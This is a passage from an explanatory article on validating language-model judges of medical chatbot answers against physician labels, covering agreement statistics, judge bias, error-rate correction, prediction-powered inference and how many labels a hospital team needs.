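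The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. This is not comparable with the physicians' 0.612, because a majority vote cancels out many individual errors and is therefore easier to agree with than a single physician. Philipp and colleagues therefore compared each physician with the majority of the other eight, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. On this fairer comparison, the judge did about as well as a typical physician, though its confidence interval of 0.619 to 0.754 means it could be noticeably worse. The weakest judges were far behind, with Gemma 3 4B, for instance, reaching only 0.327.

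#### Bias towards related models

Philipp and colleagues measured bias by comparing each judge's verdicts on a model's answers with those of judges from other model families. This separates favouritism from quality, since a good model's answers should score well with every judge. In the August version, Gemma 3 4B rated its own answers 16.3 percentage points higher than the outside judges did, and GPT-5.4 Mini rated GPT-5 Nano's answers 6.6 points higher. Qwen3-4B rated its own answers 4.4 points lower.

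The August version emphasised favouritism within model families. According to the October version, the bias could also run the other way, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rating Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers less favourably than outside judges did. Either kind of bias could change which of two chatbots with similar scores ranks higher, so it is safer to use a judge from a different family than any system it grades.

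#### Judges that never abstain

Physicians abstained more often on questions that the panel considered harder, while the two judges closest to the physicians never abstained. In the August version, Philipp and colleagues took this as a sign of "near-absent clinical metacognition", meaning that the judges did not recognise the limits of their expertise. In the October version, they narrowed the claim to how often each judge abstained, and noted that GPT-5 Nano's abstention rate never fell as difficulty rose.

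The narrower reading is more convincing. The instructions allowed abstention only for a lack of expertise, and a neurologist may lack expertise on a question about pregnancy in a way that a model trained on text from every specialty does not. But a judge that never abstains still gives no signal about which of its verdicts a physician should check.

In the August version, no combination of judges did better than Gemini 3 Flash alone. The October version reports a combination that did slightly better, but the confidence interval for the gain includes zero, and the researchers chose that combination using the same 200 sets they used to test it.

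### How physicians' disagreement limits a judge's score

If physicians disagree with each other, even a perfect judge must disagree with some of them. Suppose two physicians each label 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. With only two possible labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If two physicians each grade 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently, a judge that was always right would agree with either of them on 90% of answers. If half of the answers are correct, kappa would be 0.64 between the physicians and 0.80 between the perfect judge and either physician. A judge could score above 0.80 against a physician only by repeating some of that physician's mistakes.

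Under these assumptions, a perfect judge's kappa with a single physician is the square root of the physicians' kappa with each other. The physicians in MedQADE had a kappa of 0.612, so a perfect judge would reach about 0.78. A judge's kappa of 0.70 would be close to the limit on such a task but a poor result on one where physicians nearly always agree. A judge's kappa therefore means little unless the study also reports how well the physicians agreed.

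Majority labels raise the limit if physicians make mistakes independently. The majority of nine physicians would then be right almost every time, and a single physician's kappa with the majority of the others should also be about 0.78. The actual kappa was 0.709. One likely reason is that disagreement clusters on particular answers that truly divide physicians, which more votes would not settle.

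#### Why matching a physician is a weak test

Many studies report that a judge agrees with a physician as well as another physician does. To do this with the two imaginary physicians, the judge would have to agree with each of them 82% of the time. If its mistakes were independent of theirs, that would require it to be right 90% of the time, as they are.

A judge that shares a physician's mistakes can agree with the physician much more often than it is right. Suppose the physician mislabels 10 of 100 answers, and the judge makes the same 10 mistakes and 18 others. The two agree on 82 answers, but the judge is right on only 72. Shared mistakes are plausible when both have relied on the same faulty reference or outdated guideline.

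The test also becomes easier when the physicians do badly. In Ferreira Santos and colleagues' table, eight of the eleven language models matched or exceeded the clinicians' pooled kappa of 0.52, although they give the number as five in the text. These models were classifying patients rather than grading answers, but the comparison works the same way. GPT-4o did best, with a kappa of 0.69, but still put a third of the patients in the wrong category, usually one that was too low. The average clinician made such mistakes too, but a patient placed too low may still miss out on preventive treatment.

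A stronger test would use answers that don't depend on one physician's opinion, such as confirmed diagnoses or correctly calculated scores. Where these don't exist, the majority answer of several physicians who have not seen the reference answer is a reasonable substitute.

### When more than one rating is right

Some disagreements between physicians have no right answer. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient with knee pain to rest, use cold packs and see a doctor if the pain lasts, and an evaluator asks three physicians whether the reply is complete. One wants a warning about fever and swelling, another thinks the reply is complete as it stands, and the third could defend either verdict but has to choose one.

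Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. They distinguish three reasons why raters disagree: they interpret the item differently, they make a mistake, or they find more than one label reasonable and have to pick one. The usual way of checking a judge combines all the labels into one supposedly correct label per item, which hides why the raters disagreed.

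When physicians must pick one label, the majority label can change even if their opinions don't. Suppose 30% of physicians would accept only "complete", 30% would accept only "incomplete", and 40% would accept either. "Complete" gets 70% of the votes if the last group picks it, but only 30% if that group picks "incomplete".

This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. A strict judge that marks an answer "incomplete" whenever both verdicts are defensible would appear wrong on many answers, even though most physicians would accept its verdicts. A more lenient judge might score better by matching the labels physicians happened to choose in doubtful cases, while making more mistakes on answers the physicians were certain about.

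Guerdan and colleagues compared methods for selecting a judge, using five commercial language models that rated the toxicity of public online comments. The judge selected by a standard method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings of the same comment. This was the largest loss they reported, and the data were not medical, so the figure may not apply to clinical evaluation. Physicians are more likely to face several reasonable ratings when they rate completeness or empathy than when they check a dose against a patient's weight. When Diekmann and colleagues' judges disagreed with the experts about empathy, both ratings may sometimes have been defensible.

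One remedy is to let physicians tick every rating they consider reasonable. Another is to add a "maybe" option and instruct them to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are defensible. Abstaining in MedQADE meant that the physician lacked the expertise to decide, whereas even a specialist in the subject may have good reason to tick "maybe".

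## How many physician labels are needed to trust a judge's scores?

A team can use physician labels to estimate a judge's error rates and then correct the accuracy score the judge gives a chatbot, whether or not the judge had a reference answer. The number of labels needed depends on how good the judge and the chatbot are, and on what the team wants to decide. Most studies have had few people to do the labelling. Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 21 used between one and four human experts to check the judge, and five used 20 or more.

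### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge marks 80% of a chatbot's answers correct. On a labelled sample, it accepted 95% of the answers that physicians had marked correct and 40% of those they had marked incorrect. The first figure is its true positive rate (TPR). The second is its false positive rate (FPR), which measures over-crediting. If A is the chatbot's true accuracy, the answers that the judge accepts are partly correct ones and partly wrong ones:

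share marked correct = A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR

Solving for A gives the correction:

A = (share marked correct − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For this judge, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 0.73. If 727 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts about 691 of those and 109 of the 273 wrong ones. That makes 800 accepted answers, which matches the 0.80 in the formula.

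Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. *Med-HEAL* (2026), a study of errors in medical language models, applies it to GPT-4o's verdicts on answers about patients' records.

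This judge's raw scores overstate the accuracy of any chatbot that is right less than 89% of the time and understate the accuracy of better ones. A nearly perfect chatbot gives so few wrong answers that the judge rejects more correct answers than it accepts wrong ones. The raw scores also shrink the differences between chatbots. Two chatbots whose true accuracies are 10 points apart would appear only 5.5 points apart, even if the judge's error rates were the same for both.

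A judge that is too strict can mark far more answers unsafe than clinicians do. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main judge marked 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while the majority of clinicians marked 6.7% unsafe. The judge caught every answer that the clinicians considered unsafe, but it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Because there were only about eight unsafe answers, a judge that misses a third of unsafe answers in the long run could still have caught them all.

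### When the error rates come from easier questions

The corrected accuracy can be wrong if the judge's error rates on patients' questions differ from the measured ones. Suppose the team measured the false positive rate of 0.40 on exam-style questions, but patients ask harder ones, on which the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers and the same share of correct ones. If the judge still marks 80% of answers correct, the team will still calculate an accuracy of 73%, which is too high.

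| False positive rate on patients' questions | True accuracy | Team's overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 73% | None |
| 0.50 | 67% | 6 points |
| 0.60 | 57% | 16 points |
| 0.70 | 40% | 33 points |

Each further rise of 0.10 does more damage than the last because the formula divides by the gap between the two rates, which gets smaller. The larger errors in the table are plausible for a judge without a reference, since Krumdick and colleagues' judges graded little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer.

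Lee and colleagues say the judge's error rates may also change with the length or style of an answer. They suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. A hospital could do the same for routine and difficult questions, though each group would need its own labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method avoids estimating error rates altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for combining a small set of careful measurements with a large set of machine predictions. For a judge, it has two steps:

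1. Average the judge's scores over all the answers that nobody has labelled.
2. On the labelled sample, subtract the judge's score from the physicians' label for each answer, average the differences, and add the result to the first average.

Suppose the judge marks 80% of 10,000 unlabelled answers correct. On a random sample of 200 other answers, the judge marks 160 correct and the physicians mark 145 correct. The judge's rate on this sample is 7.5 percentage points higher than the physicians', so subtracting 7.5 points from 80% gives an estimate of 72.5%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is lenient, strict or erratic, provided that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation. The method also works for scores from 1 to 5.

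The uncertainty comes from both steps. With N unlabelled and n labelled answers:

variance = Var(score) / N + Var(label − score) / n

Having the judge score more answers makes the first term tiny, so the variance is then almost entirely the second term. If the team used the labels alone, the variance would be Var(label) / n. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed when the difference between label and score varies less than the label. If the judge and the physicians accept about the same share of answers, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between scores and labels. Below that, the method gives a higher variance than using the labels alone.

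A tuned version removes that risk. It adjusts the physicians' average by only a fraction, λ, of the gap between the judge's average scores on the unlabelled and labelled answers. Setting λ to 0 gives the judge no influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with the best choice of λ its variance is never larger than that from the labels alone. In practice, the team has to estimate λ from the same small sample, so the guarantee is only approximate.

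### What 200 labels buy

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these methods. The table applies them to the judge with rates of 0.95 and 0.40, a chatbot with a true accuracy of 73%, and 10,000 unlabelled answers. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| Method | Margin with 200 random labels | Labels needed for a margin of ±5 points |
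|---|---|---|
| Physician labels alone | ±6.2 points | About 305 |
| Error-rate correction | ±8.1 points | About 550 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points | About 220 |
| Tuned version | ±4.9 points | About 195 |

A team that wanted only the chatbot's overall accuracy would do better to ignore this judge than to use the error-rate correction. The correction divides by 0.55, which magnifies every sampling error by a factor of 1.8. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the correction has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect.

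Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about when the correction is worthwhile. They assume unlimited unlabelled answers and a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. By their formula, the correction can beat labels alone only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the correction is better only for chatbots with an accuracy between 17% and 83%, which excludes most chatbots that a hospital would consider using. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

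The paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example marks 30% of answers correct and has a false positive rate of 0.30, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the lower half of the interval, which would be below zero, is cut off. A working chatbot would have an accuracy above zero, so 200 labels would probably give a wider interval.

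Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of each data set, or 41 to 49 votes, as the labelled sample. In some cases, intervals based on the judge's raw scores never contained the true win rate in 1,000 repetitions. At 90% confidence, the error-rate correction gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while the tuned method gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. By the standard formula, the labelled votes alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so judges this weak added nothing useful.

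Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it has one advantage. It can use labels from a different chatbot, even one that is right more or less often, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Suppose the labels come from an older chatbot that was right 90% of the time. The judge with rates of 0.95 and 0.40 would have marked 89.5% of its answers correct, which is half a point too low. Prediction-powered inference would add that half point to the new chatbot's raw score of 80% and give 80.5%, when the truth is 73%. The error-rate correction still gives 73%, because it doesn't depend on how many of the older answers were correct. But a judge that favours one model family may not make errors at the same rates on both chatbots, so labelling a fresh random sample of the new chatbot's answers is safer.

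### Why a judge can rarely save more than half the labels

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) first show that the number of labels any such method can save depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many answers the judge grades, each label used with the judge can replace at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone. The method can therefore save at most a fraction ρ² of the labels, or a quarter when the correlation is 0.5.

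Their main theorem, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, says that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates cannot cut the number of labels by more than half. It rests on four assumptions:

- Verdicts are binary, such as correct or incorrect.
- The labelled answers are a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels and the judge's verdicts, without modelling how the two vary from question to question.
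- The judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

The last assumption can hold even for a judge that looks accurate. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a judge that agrees with the physicians on 93% of answers makes more mistakes than the chatbot, so its rejections don't reliably identify wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that the squared correlation is then at most 0.5.

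When the judge with rates of 0.95 and 0.40 grades the chatbot with 73% accuracy, its squared correlation is 0.375. Combining its scores with 200 physician labels then gives an estimate at most as precise as one from 320 labels alone. When it grades a chatbot with 95% accuracy, the squared correlation falls to 0.20, and the equivalent is at most 250 labels. A judge therefore tends to save fewer labels as the chatbots it grades improve.

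Dorner and colleagues found modest savings in practice too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they used each judge's own answers as the key. This cut the number of labels needed by at least half only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts saved less than half, though they came close for some models. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes or no helped, but the savings were still less than half when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem concerns the judge's accuracy relative to the chatbot's, so the limit remains if both improve together.

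#### How references and source material change the limit

A judge can exceed this limit if grading is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, the limit rises from twofold to fourfold. Giving the judge information that the chatbot lacked, such as a reference answer, can make grading easier.

The rare-disease study allows a rough estimate of how many labels a reference could save. GPT-4o's correlation with the specialists' yes-or-no verdicts was 0.415 without a reference and 0.500 with one, so the largest possible saving rises from 17% to 25% of the labels. The judge of chatbot replies at the Mayo Clinic, which was given approved guidance, did much better, though the guidance may not be the reason. Its verdicts imply a squared correlation of about 0.70 with the physicians', so each label could give as much precision as more than three labels without the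 judge. The theorem's limit didn't apply because the judge agreed with the physicians on 93% of replies, while the chatbot was right on only 72%.

High agreement with physicians doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed or rank chatbots fairly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 93% agreement could overstate or understate a chatbot's accuracy by up to 7 points. If it overstates one chatbot's accuracy and understates another's, their true accuracies would have to differ by more than 14 points to guarantee a correct ranking. In an extreme case, a judge that uses its own answers as the key can reverse the ranking of models better than itself. If two chatbots correctly answer every question the judge gets right, the one that also answers more of the remaining questions correctly will differ from the judge more often and score lower.

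### Setting bounds on the judge's error rates

A team with very few labels may do better with a slightly biased but steadier estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get one by limiting how bad the judge can be. Their method jointly estimates the chatbot's failure rate, the share of failures the judge catches, and the share of good answers the judge wrongly flags. It picks the values that best explain both the labelled and the unlabelled answers while keeping the two judge rates within bounds.

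The method uses the labelled sample to restrict the judge's catch rate to an interval. If physicians find 20 failures and the judge catches 16, the interval is about 0.67 to 0.87. This is a 75% interval, so it will miss the true rate about a quarter of the time, and the estimate will then be biased. A wider interval would miss less often but would also reduce the estimate's variance less. The interval narrows automatically as physicians label more cases.

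Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, but not on clinical data. It reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to 9% compared with tuned prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Adding about 10% more labels would have a similar effect. Applying the method separately to answers grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to adding about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

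Their analysis also shows that, for a chatbot that fails on 5% of answers, a small error in measuring how often the judge flags good answers distorts the estimated failure rate 19 times as much as an equal error in measuring how often it catches failures. A team that wants an accurate overall score should therefore focus on measuring how often the judge flags good answers. For patient safety, the failures that the judge misses matter more, so one sample may not serve both purposes well.

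### Deciding which answers can skip review

A hospital can't use an accurate average to decide which answers a clinician can safely leave unchecked. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied this decision using five open-weight models that answered questions about X-rays, scans, pathology slides and other medical images. Each answer had a confidence score. The researchers looked for a confidence threshold for which they could be 95% sure that no more than 20% of the answers above it were wrong. They call the share of answers above such a threshold the certified coverage.

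Certifying answers to even this loose standard took many labels. With a single threshold for all five models, 250 or fewer labelled questions were not enough to certify any answers. On SLAKE, a set of questions about scans and X-rays, one confidence score trained on ordinary photographs certified 6.8% of answers with 1,000 labels. Using half of those labels to retrain the score on medical images and the other half to set the threshold raised this to 37.6%. On pathology slides, 2,500 labels were enough to certify 11.4% of answers. No method certified any answers at a 5% error rate.

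Retraining was sometimes a worse use of the labels. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, using all 500 SLAKE labels to set the threshold certified 48.7% of answers, while using half of them for retraining certified 5.1%. A hospital that uses a single model can try both approaches on the same labels.

Two other results apply to any labelled sample. First, when the researchers chose the lowest threshold that kept errors at or below 20% in the sample, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. The certified thresholds, which allow for chance, exceeded that limit in 1 of 210. Second, treating five models' answers to the same question as independent observations raised the certified coverage for one score from 6.0% to 26.9%, but the guarantee on the error rate no longer held. Similarly, 150 physician labels on answers to 25 questions provide less evidence than 150 labels on answers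 to 150 questions.

#### Verdicts that change when the rubric changes

The correctness labels in this study came from a language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, which had the image and the reference answer. No clinician checked them. One of the researchers, who is not a medical expert, graded 200 free-text answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 96.5% of them. In six of the seven disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the researcher accepted, so this judge erred towards strictness.

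The researchers then reworded the judge's grading rubric and repeated the test on the same 200 answers. A shorter version changed 4.0% of the verdicts and a longer version changed 6.0%. But running the original rubric a second time changed 5.5%, so the effect of rewording was indistinguishable from the judge's ordinary inconsistency. A team that tests a new rubric should first run the old one twice, or it may credit the new wording with changes that would have happened anyway. Rewording may also matter more for judges without a reference answer, whose verdicts depend more on how they interpret the criteria.

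### A procedure for a hospital team

A hospital can narrow down its choice of judge before asking its own physicians for labels. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a set of tests on maternal and child health, packages 6,853 physician verdicts from HealthBench so that anyone can check a judge against them. They can rule out a poor judge, but they don't show how a good one will perform on the hospital's own patients and guidelines. For that, the team needs local labels:

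1. *Choose the decision and the margin.* Comparing two chatbots that differ by 3 points takes far more labels than ruling out one that is wrong a third of the time. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning the size of the sample.
2. *Sample by difficulty and risk.* Divide the answers into groups, such as routine questions, difficult questions and questions about drug doses, and draw at random within each. Then weight each group by its share of real use. If a chatbot is right on 90% of routine answers and 60% of high-risk ones, and a tenth of its answers are high-risk, its overall accuracy is 87%, although a sample with equal numbers of both would show 75%.
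3. *Label without seeing the judge's verdict.* Physicians should have the patient's notes but not the name of the chatbot or, ideally, the judge's reference answer. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, offers a workable pattern. Two clinicians independently label 200 items for each measure, and a third settles clear disagreements.
4. *Measure over-crediting separately.* Report how many wrong answers the judge accepted and how many correct ones it rejected, overall and for each high-risk group.
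5. *Test the final judge on new labels.* If the team uses labels to choose a prompt or train the judge, those labels will make the judge look better than it is. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges in workplace tasks, recommends repeating the final comparison on data that played no part in the tuning.

The fourth step usually determines how many labels the team needs, because only wrong answers provide information about over-crediting. Even if the judge accepts none of 60 wrong answers, the team can conclude only that its false positive rate is probably below 5%. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, the team would need to label about 600 randomly chosen answers to find 60 wrong ones. It can find them faster by choosing questions that are likely to cause mistakes. The study in which the judge flagged 44% of answers used this approach for a separate sample of 72 answers,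 choosing cases with missing information and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer. It did not use the judge's verdicts to choose the sample, because doing so would distort the measured error rates unless the team corrected for it.

Some physician labels may be better used to train a judge than to test it. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that training a small judge on 93 physician-scored responses from just two cases made it better at grading diagnostic reasoning. Those 93 labels can't also be used to test the trained judge.

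The team should repeat the check whenever the judge, the chatbot or the relevant guideline changes, but the amount of new labelling depends on which one changed. A new judge can grade the stored answers, and the team can compare its verdicts to the existing labels with little extra work. A new chatbot writes new answers, so physicians have to label a fresh sample. After a guideline change, some of the stored labels may be wrong, so physicians need to review every answer that the new recommendation affects before the team uses those labels again.
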